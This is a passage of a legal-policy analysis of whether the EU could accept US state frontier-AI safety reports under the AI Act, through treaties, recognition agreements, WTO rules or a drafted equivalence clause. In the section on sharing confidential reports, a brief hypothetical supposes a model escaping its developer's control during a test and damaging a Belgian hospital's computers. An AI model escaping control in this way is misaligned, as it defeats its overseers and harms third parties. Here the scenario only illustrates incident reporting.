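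### What a treaty could change

Under Article 216(2) TFEU, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. They also prevail over ordinary EU legislation. In *IATA and ELFAA* (2006), airlines argued that the EU's rules on compensating delayed passengers conflicted with the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. The Court of Justice accepted that the Convention would prevail over the EU regulation, but found no conflict between them.

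A treaty could therefore provide that a developer satisfies Article 55's duty to report serious incidents if it sends a complete report to Cal OES within two days and Cal OES forwards the report to the AI Office. It could go much further and let developers use a framework that complies with SB 53 in place of a European one. The Commission couldn't lawfully adopt either rule by implementing act, but it would have to apply either one if a treaty contained it.

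A developer might not be able to enforce such a treaty in court. EU courts let companies rely on a treaty only if its nature allows this and the relevant provision is clear, precise and unconditional. A promise to "work towards" accepting each other's reports would fail that test. The EU also often includes a clause in its trade agreements that rules out such claims. To be safe, the two sides would want the EU to amend the Act as well.

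A treaty also ranks below the EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Parliament, the Council, the Commission or a member state can ask the Court to check a draft against them before the EU concludes it. In 2017, the Court blocked a draft agreement with Canada on airline passenger data because parts of it violated the rights to privacy and data protection. A deal on safety reports would be easier to defend, unless it transferred users' personal data without safeguards.

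### Who has to agree in Europe

Article 207 TFEU covers trade agreements, and Article 218 sets out the general procedure for international agreements. The Commission recommends opening talks, the Council authorises them, and the Commission normally negotiates. The Council then decides whether to sign, usually by qualified majority. Parliament must consent before the Council can conclude the agreement, because Parliament and the Council adopt laws like the AI Act together.

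For example, in September 2026 the Commission proposed a framework agreement with the United States on exchanging border security data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom* (2026). The Council would decide whether to sign it and then ask for Parliament's consent. The framework would set only general rules, and separate agreements between member states and the US would govern the exchanges.

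An agreement would need the European Parliament's consent, which Parliament could refuse. In February 2010 it rejected an EU-US agreement on bank transfer data, and the two sides had to negotiate a new one. Members who want stricter enforcement of the AI Act would probably ask why a deal on safety reports should leave out manipulation.

A member state couldn't offer the US a separate deal, because only the EU may conclude an agreement that would affect its common rules. An agreement that changed how companies comply with Chapter V would clearly affect them. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, could press for an agreement in the Council but couldn't sign one itself.

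### What the 1998 agreement covers

The EU and the US already have a mutual recognition treaty, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998). Its annexes cover telecommunication equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational craft, good manufacturing practice for medicines, and medical devices.

For telecommunication equipment, the US designates laboratories competent to apply the European rules. Once a laboratory is on the agreement's list, an American manufacturer can have a radio tested there and use the result in Europe. European laboratories can test against American rules in the same way. Neither side has to accept the other's technical rules, and an article on preserving regulatory authority lets each choose its own level of protection.

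An AI agreement that followed this pattern would let an American laboratory test a model for biological risks under European requirements. A developer might avoid a second round of testing, but it couldn't use a weaker Californian test to meet the European duty. The agreement also wouldn't help with documents such as the copyright policy, because laboratories don't produce them.

The annex on medicines comes closer to recognising a regulator's work. The *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* treats two regulatory systems as equivalent if they are comparable enough for inspection reports to show whether a factory meets the legal requirements, even if their procedures differ. A European authority can then rely on an American inspector's report about a factory in New Jersey without sending its own inspector.

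No American regulator could play the same role for frontier AI. Cal OES receives reports but doesn't inspect laboratories or test models, so an EU official would learn little from its file beyond what the company had written. The medicines annex also took a long time to work. The two sides replaced it in 2017, and the US didn't finish recognising every member state's inspectors until 2019. The annexes on electrical safety and medical devices never became fully operational.

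Mutual recognition depended mainly on trust. The preamble, as reproduced in the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, refers to the need for confidence that the other side's assessments will remain reliable. The US Food and Drug Administration and its European counterparts had inspected factories for decades before they relied on each other, a history that the AI Office and the Illinois auditors lack.

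A treaty can recognise rules as well as inspections. A 1999 EU-US agreement on animal products sets up a process for each side to recognise the other's health measures as equivalent. The importing side decides whether the exporter's measures achieve the protection it wants. A frontier AI treaty could copy this process, but the Commission would have to compare SB 53 with Articles 53 and 55 duty by duty.

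### What the Commission can sign by itself

Because treaties take so long, the Commission has sometimes tried to reach agreements with the United States without the Council. Two cases that France brought show what the Commission may do on its own.

In 1991 the Commission signed an agreement with the US on antitrust enforcement. The two sides promised to notify each other of cases affecting the other's interests, exchange information and coordinate their investigations. The Commission argued that it could sign because it already enforced competition law inside the EU. In *France v Commission* (C-327/91, 1994), the Court annulled the Commission's act concluding the agreement. It held that the agreement was binding and that the Commission's powers inside the EU did not give it the Council's power to conclude treaties. The Council and the Commission approved the agreement together in 1995.

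By the same reasoning, the Commission's power to supervise AI models doesn't let it promise the US that it will accept American reports. The AI Office would be in roughly the same position as the competition officials were in 1991.

The later *France v Commission* (C-233/02, 2004) concerned guidelines on regulatory cooperation that encouraged EU and US officials to consult each other early when drafting technical rules. France argued that the guidelines also needed the Council's approval. The Court dismissed the case because the two sides had intended the guidelines to be voluntary, and that intention decided whether they were binding.

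The Court added that an agreement isn't within the Commission's power just because it is non-binding. It applied this in *Council v Commission* (2016), annulling the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding text on a Swiss financial contribution to the EU. Accepting that text was a policy choice for the Council to make.

| Instrument | Who agrees for the EU | Possible effect on US reports |
|---|---|---|
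| Treaty on frontier AI | The Council, with Parliament's consent | The reports count towards Article 55, fully or in part |
| Mutual recognition agreement like the one from 1998 | The Council, with Parliament's consent | The AI Office accepts American laboratories' tests under EU rules |
| Confidentiality arrangement | Probably the Commission | Regulators can exchange confidential information |
| Voluntary guidelines | The Commission, with the Council's approval if they involve a policy choice | Regulators align their forms and testing methods |

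The Commission could probably agree on voluntary guidelines with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for recording cyber test results. If each side then asked for the same record, developers would save work without any change in the law. Guidelines on when the EU should accept American safety frameworks would be riskier, because they would come close to the policy choice that the Court reserved for the Council.

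### Who could bind California or New York

Even if the Commission wanted an agreement, it would have trouble finding the right US partner, because the reports are made under state laws, while the US Constitution gives the federal government control over treaties. States cannot enter into any treaty, and they need the consent of Congress for an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power.

An international agreement can override state law even if the Senate never approved it. California once required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The federal government, meanwhile, agreed with Germany on a different way to settle Holocaust-era claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that California could not enforce its law because it interfered with the president's foreign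 policy.

That power is better suited to removing state disclosures than to keeping them. The EU would need to know that California will keep requiring the reports and will share the confidential ones. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal programme. It's unsettled whether that rule also applies to treaties, so a federal promise that Cal OES would send its files to the EU might not be enforceable.

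Insurance is the best precedent because American states supervise that industry too. In 2017 the EU and the US signed an agreement under which states had to stop requiring qualifying European reinsurers to post collateral for their American business. In return, the EU left supervision of American insurance groups' worldwide operations to their home supervisors. If states did not change their laws within about five years, federal law would override them.

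That agreement rested on a 2010 federal statute that let negotiators displace state insurance law in this way. No such statute exists for frontier AI, but Congress could write one. Congress might also create a federal regulator that could deal directly with the AI Office. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) lists a House bill that would establish federal oversight of advanced AI.

States can also join a federal agreement voluntarily. Thirty-seven states, including California, New York and Illinois, agreed to open some of their contracts to foreign bidders under the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement. A treaty on frontier AI safety reports could likewise list the states that agree to take part, and the EU could remove a state that repeals its law.

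California already works directly with a foreign government, Quebec's, and each accepts the other's emission allowances in its carbon market. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that the arrangement was an unconstitutional treaty or compact and intruded on federal foreign policy. A federal district court rejected those arguments in 2020. The court gave weight to California's freedom to leave the arrangement, so a non-binding memorandum with the EU would be legally safer for the state than a binding commitment.

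Cal OES and the AI Office might use such a memorandum to explain their forms to each other or discuss trends in incidents. In December 2025, state lawmakers discussed AI governance with members of the European Parliament and Commission staff, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. But a memorandum couldn't change a developer's European duties, and a federal government hostile to foreign AI rules might sue again.

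### Sharing confidential reports

Regulators may need to exchange files even if neither accepts the other's law. Article 78(5) of the Act, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in third countries where necessary. Any exchange requires an existing confidentiality arrangement and must follow the relevant international and trade agreements.

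The article refers to "regulatory authorities of third countries", not only national ones, so Cal OES or New York's financial regulator could arguably qualify. An arrangement would have to give the information at least adequate protection, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* page mentions trade secrets, intellectual property and public security among the interests at stake. California exempts the reports that developers file under SB 53 from its public records law. Before sending California any information, the Commission would want to know whether that exemption also covers what it sends.

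Article 78(5) seems to imply that the Commission can make these arrangements, but a binding one could conflict with the 1994 judgment on the antitrust agreement. A voluntary arrangement would carry less risk, but the Commission would have to trust the American regulator to keep to it.

State law determines whether the Commission can see American filings, since Article 78 gives it no right to them. New York's law is worded more broadly than California's SB 53, which lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies but doesn't mention foreign regulators.

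Suppose a model escapes its developer's control during a test in San Francisco and damages a hospital's computers in Belgium. The developer reports the incident to Cal OES in confidence. If California changed its law and signed an arrangement with the Commission, the AI Office might receive that report from Cal OES and compare it with the developer's own account. The developer would still have to report to the AI Office on time, because a report shared between regulators doesn't fulfil the developer's duty unless a law or treaty makes it count.

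### What WTO rules require

Recital 127 of the AI Act refers to the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which has rules on accepting other countries' regulations. Article 2.7 of the agreement requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent if they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. Article 6 has a similar rule for foreign test results and encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements.

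These duties are weak. If the US asked the EU to accept SB 53, the EU would have to consider the request seriously, but it could refuse because SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation or smaller cyberattacks. The EU would find it harder to justify rejecting an American laboratory's biology test that gave the same assurance as a European one.

It's also doubtful that the TBT Agreement applies to AI models, because it covers trade in goods. It clearly covers a medical scanner with built-in AI. The EU notified its 2021 proposal for the Act under the agreement, but that draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. A customer in Madrid who uses a model on a server in Oregon is most likely buying a service. Downloaded model weights are harder to classify, since WTO members have long disagreed about whether digital products are goods or services.

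If models are services, the relevant treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Its Article VII lets a country recognise "requirements met" abroad, by agreement or on its own initiative. The country must then give other interested countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate a comparable agreement or show that their requirements deserve the same treatment. But the article concerns the authorisation, licensing or certification of service suppliers, and Chapter V of the AI Act provides for none of these in the usual sense.

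Even if Article VII doesn't apply, GATS generally forbids members from treating suppliers from one country better than like suppliers from another. If the EU accepted an incomplete Californian report as full compliance, a South Korean developer with a similar report under Korean law could fairly object, and so could a Chinese developer. This is another reason for an agreement to specify what a report must contain. Any country whose developers produce such reports could then ask to join.

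A developer couldn't use WTO rules to challenge a Commission decision in the EU's courts. The Court of Justice held in *Portugal v Council* (1999) that it does not, in principle, review EU legislation against WTO agreements. The US government would have to bring a WTO dispute on the developer's behalf. That would be slow and possibly inconclusive, because the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019.

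### The trade talks

The most recent EU-US trade framework uses some of the vocabulary of recognition but doesn't mention the AI Act. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), dated 21 August, followed a meeting between Donald Trump and Ursula von der Leyen at Turnberry in Scotland. The German Marshall Fund (2025) points out that the statement isn't legally binding.

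The statement goes furthest on cars, where the two sides "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards". This would be a much larger concession than accepting test results, as the 1998 agreement does. The two sides also promise more technical cooperation between their standards organisations in key sectors, but they do not name AI as one of them.

In another passage, the EU promises to work on American concerns about applying its corporate due diligence law to companies from countries with "relevant high-quality regulations". That law makes large companies look for human rights and environmental problems in their supply chains. A frontier developer would want a similar promise about AI, but this one is vague and refers to countries, and the US has no federal frontier safety law.

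The statement also commits the two sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". US negotiators could argue that the AI Act is one, but the paragraph gives that argument little support because its examples are charges for using telecoms networks and customs duties on electronic transmissions.

The EU and the United States have promised to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, which is the closest thing to a new recognition treaty between them. In *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (June 2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE urged both sides to turn this promise into a first set of commitments, including relying on each other's assessment bodies and accepting agreed test results. The proposal resembles the 1998 agreement, and the paper focuses on products. A tested router might help protect a data centre that holds model weights,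 but the AI Office would still have to judge the developer's security as a whole.

The EU has meanwhile carried out its promises on tariffs. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) reports that Parliament approved the deal by 440 votes to 151 and that the dispute over the EU's digital laws remained open. The Council adopted the two regulations implementing the tariff commitments later in June, according to *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (EUbusiness, 2026). Neither step changed the AI Act.

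Relations have since become more difficult. Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reported that Washington had renewed its trade pressure by mid-August. In November the US wanted to expand Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a wider economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes EU countries' objections to vague definitions, the treatment of superintelligence and possible limits on their freedom to regulate. Governments that worry about losing regulatory autonomy through a supply-chain pact seem unlikely to accept a treaty that replaces parts of the AI Act with US state law.

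### The two governments' positions on international AI rules

The Commission wants international rules that would add oversight. In September it joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing before release, common standards and shared reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States did not sign, and neither did France, the UK or China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

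A shared format for incident reports could help developers more than a trade deal would. If the participating governments agreed on one form and one set of deadlines, a company could send the same report to each of them, though their laws would still have to define incidents in compatible ways.

The US government opposes international AI regulation because it thinks such rules would harm innovation, and Trump has called existential risks from AI a "hoax". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Virkkunen nevertheless promised to keep seeking an international agreement. She argued that regulation can support innovation by building trust, and said that the EU would continue enforcing its own rules in the meantime.

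According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen saw this as an opportunity to discuss global AI governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

Congress can't negotiate a treaty with the EU, but it could pass a federal reporting law or authorise an agreement like the one on insurance. Trump could veto either, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A binding agreement on frontier safety reports therefore looks unlikely before his term ends in January 2029, unless the administration changes its position.

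## Amending the Act to add an equivalence clause

The EU could close the gap without US help by adding an equivalence clause for frontier models to the Act. No official proposal for one appears to exist. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment, listed nine kinds of simplification, none of which concerned foreign law.

### The procedure and the timetable

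Adding an equivalence clause would require the full legislative process, which starts with a Commission proposal. Parliament or the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons.

Parliament and the Council can add provisions to a Commission proposal. They seem to have done so with the equivalence clause for EU product laws, since the Commission's summary of its changes to Article 2 mentioned only real-world testing. A member of Parliament could try to add a similar clause for foreign laws the next time the Commission proposes to amend the Act.

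The 2026 amendment came into force just over eight months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. According to the European Union text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council decided on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

Lawmakers were in a hurry because the rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August, before the standards were ready. An equivalence clause has no such deadline. The Commission skipped an impact assessment in 2025, but it would find it hard to do so again because there are real options to compare, such as which duties to include. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A clause proposed in early 2027 might become law by the end of that year if everyone treated it as minor, or in 2030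 if it reopened all of Chapter V.

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out when the Commission must review the Act. By 2 August 2028, it must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, it must report on the Act as a whole and, "where appropriate", propose amendments. It must report on enforcement by 2 August 2031.

The 2029 report is the most natural occasion for an equivalence clause. The Commission will have had three years of enforcement by then, and the first Illinois audits should be available. The Commission must also consider findings from "other relevant bodies or sources", so developers could submit evidence of how much work they do twice. But Article 112 doesn't mention foreign law, and it doesn't entitle anyone to a proposal from the Commission.

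Supporters of an equivalence clause don't have to wait until 2029, because Article 112(10) requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary" and sets no date for doing so. It lists technology, health, safety and fundamental rights as matters to take into account. New US laws aren't on the list, but the words "in particular" allow for other reasons.

### Substitute-compliance clauses in US law

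European drafters could adapt the clauses in the three state laws that let a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's. Under SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, the federal rule must have equivalent reporting standards and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to California.

California can designate federal guidance as well as federal law, so a developer that declares it will follow a voluntary standard could make that standard binding on itself. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that a similar rule in Illinois could let the state's attorney general enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce.

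The New York clause is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois one is in the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of federal rules | Optional | Optional | Mandatory |
| State duties replaced | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole law |
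| Extra condition | None | The developer sends the state copies of its federal reports | The federal rule must require equivalent independent audits |
| If the federal rule stops qualifying | The state revokes the designation | The state revokes the designation | The state updates its online guidance |
| Foreign rules | Not included | Not included | Not included |

Illinois's clause is the broadest because it can treat a developer as compliant with "this Act", not just with the section on incidents. It applies only to the extent that the developer meets the federal rule, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets it as covering only the corresponding state requirements. That interpretation seems right, because otherwise a federal rule on incidents and audits could excuse a developer from publishing a transparency report.

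For now, the Illinois agency probably has nothing to designate. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes federal policy as favouring voluntary, industry-led measures. According to CSIS, the June 2026 executive order only set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.

None of the three laws accepts EU filings. New York's law adds its duties to those under other laws, so a developer couldn't claim that complying in New York excuses it elsewhere. Published accounts of the House and Senate drafts focus on overriding state law and on federal powers over releases, so it is unclear whether either draft would accept an EU filing.

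The closest thing to recognition of EU rules is still the separate Illinois liability bill, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly synopsis. The bill refers to European requirements "adopted under Article 56" of the AI Act, presumably the Code. As introduced, it would accept a developer's promise to follow those requirements without requiring the developer to show that it had kept the promise.

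### A model clause

A European clause could combine parts of the state laws with parts of EMIR and Article 2(13). It might read:

> 1. The Commission may adopt delegated acts listing laws of third countries, or of their states or regions, that protect people in the Union at least as well as a duty in Article 55(1). Each act shall name the duty, the risks it covers and anything that a provider's documents must contain.
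> 2. The Commission may list a law only if it is binding and a public authority effectively supervises and enforces it.
> 3. A provider that declares its reliance on a listed law, and complies with that law and the act listing it, shall be deemed to have fulfilled the named duty for the named risks.
> 4. The provider shall send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each document when it publishes or files that document under the listed law. Articles 91 to 93 shall continue to apply.
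> 5. A breach of the listed law shall count as a breach of the named duty.
> 6. The Commission shall review each listing every two years. A listing shall lapse when the law ceases to apply, and providers shall then have three months to fulfil the named duty directly.

The clause leaves out Article 53 because US safety reports contain little of what that article requires. The Commission could list a law as equivalent for a single Article 55 duty, or even a single risk. If it accepted California's rules on biological weapons, developers would still have to assess manipulation under the EU's rules.

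The test in paragraph 1 compares levels of protection, as Article 2(13) does for product laws, so the foreign law wouldn't need the same wording. The test refers to people in the Union because a US state's law can protect that state's residents without protecting Europeans. For example, the warning California requires within 24 hours of a danger to life might go only to the police in San Francisco.

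The Commission would decide by delegated act. EMIR uses implementing acts for similar decisions, but a delegated act gives Parliament and the Council a chance to object, which might make them more willing to grant the Commission this power. But withdrawing recognition by delegated act could also take up to six months, since either institution can double the three-month objection period. Revoking the Commission's power wouldn't end existing recognition, because acts already in force remain valid under Article 97. Paragraph 6 therefore makes a listing lapse automatically.

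The hardest choice is whether the clause should recognise a whole legal regime or single documents. If it recognises a regime, the Commission compares the laws once and every compliant company benefits. That works well if the law sets the level of protection, but SB 53 mostly leaves that level to each company's framework.

The Commission could avoid this problem by recognising single documents, but it would have to read each one, much as it does under Article 53(4) today. The model clause instead recognises the regime and lets the Commission set minimum contents for the documents. For example, the Commission could list SB 53 for biological risks only where the company's framework sets measurable thresholds and requires outside testing.

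### California's law under the clause

Suppose the clause is in force and the Commission is deciding whether to list SB 53.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | Probable decision | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | No | SB 53 sets no standard for the tests |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Possibly, for biological and similar weapons | The threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
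| Report serious incidents | Possibly, for incidents that both laws cover | The 15-day deadline |
| Protect the model | No | SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer secures unreleased weights |

The death threshold for biological weapons may hardly matter in practice, because a laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would probably run the same test whether it was worried about 40 deaths or 60. But the EU has no minimum number of deaths, so the legal difference looks like a clear reason to refuse equivalence. The Commission would have to decide whether to compare what the laws require or what companies do under them. The test in paragraph 1 is about the law, so the Commission would probably need to add a condition that the company's assessment ignore the threshold.

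It is also hard to say whether the states' incident reporting rules are equivalent, because Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The law firm Freshfields noted that California's 15-day deadline resembles the Act's outer limit for most types of serious incident, but that limit applies to high-risk systems, not models. The Code sets a 15-day deadline for the least serious harms, while California allows 15 days for some of the worst. The Commission could more easily accept the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. It would still have to require information about possible corrective measures, which Article 55 mentions but the state forms do not.

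SB 53 as a whole might not meet the requirement of effective enforcement. Freshfields describes its civil penalties as applying to large frontier developers, so a start-up with $100 million in revenue might miss a reporting deadline without risking a fine. For the company in the earlier example, with $2 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of that revenue. SB 53 has also applied for less than a year, so there is little enforcement to judge it by.

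Another difficulty is that paragraph 5 would require the Commission to interpret Californian law. If the Commission thought a company had broken its own framework and California's attorney general disagreed, the Commission could wait for a Californian court to rule, perhaps for years, or impose its own reading of the Californian statute. It would probably prefer to list as little as possible to avoid such cases.

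New York could bring its reports closer to the EU's over time without new legislation. Its financial regulator may consider additional reporting rules, including rules on information after an incident and on sending frameworks to the state.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws "substantially harmonized", which suggests that the Commission could assess them together. But Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's law as another unique state standard, and the incident deadlines give that description some support. The Commission could use much of the same analysis for all three laws but would need a separate decision for each state.

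### The case for a clause

Nobody prominent appears to have campaigned for or against this clause, so most of the arguments come from related debates. The most obvious argument in favour is that the clause would reduce duplicate reporting. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission reported that the businesses and other groups it consulted widely supported lower compliance costs. It estimated that the proposed changes would save €297 million to €433 million.

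That package covered many businesses, though, and especially helped smaller ones. An equivalence clause would mainly help a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and those that have signed the Code can already attach their US documents to European reports. The AI Office would also need staff to study foreign laws and track changes to them.

A second argument for the clause is that it would let safety researchers spend less time on paperwork and more on safety. This is plausible, since the people who run the tests probably also help write the reports. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of the hours this would save, and the testing itself is probably more work than the reporting. A clause that kept the Act's level of protection would still require the tests for manipulation and for help to human attackers.

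The third argument is that a clause could make disclosures easier to compare. CSIS sees the four elements common to every framework it compared as an emerging global baseline. It also reports that Anthropic offered legislators its own transparency proposal for use at the federal, state or international level. Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. If other governments did the same, researchers could compare models more easily.

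An equivalence clause could also give companies less reason to adopt a common format if the EU accepted Californian, New York and perhaps Korean documents as they were. A shared technical standard would be a better way to promote a common format, though it would take longer.

### The case against a clause

The main argument against an equivalence clause is that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current state law, according to CSIS's comparison. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to enforce the Code fully, so they would presumably object to anything that let companies do less.

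The model clause addresses this by limiting each listing to particular risks. That protects the EU's wider rules, but it could split one subject between two laws. A company might assess unsupervised cyberattacks under SB 53 and attacks directed by people under Article 55, even though the same team would run both sets of tests. It might then be simpler to write one European assessment.

Another objection is that the EU would depend on state laws that the federal government may override. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation. A December 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

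Congress may not displace state laws soon. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described federal legislation as unlikely in the near term. If a state law were displaced, paragraph 6 would give companies three months to switch to the EU's rules. A careful company would therefore keep its EU compliance file ready, which would use up much of the time the clause was meant to save.

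Finally, the Commission could lose direct access to information. Even if California let its officials share incident reports with the Commission, those officials would first have to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and national security. The model clause therefore requires developers to send copies directly to the AI Office, as New York does for federal reports, and keeps the Commission's power to request more information.

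Even a duty to send copies might fail if the US government stopped a developer from sending them. In June 2026, according to CSIS, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models. A similar order covering safety information could interfere with reporting under any version of the Act. Today, a developer that withheld a required report would breach Article 55, but under an equivalence clause without a duty to send copies, it could count as compliant while the Commission knew nothing about the incident.
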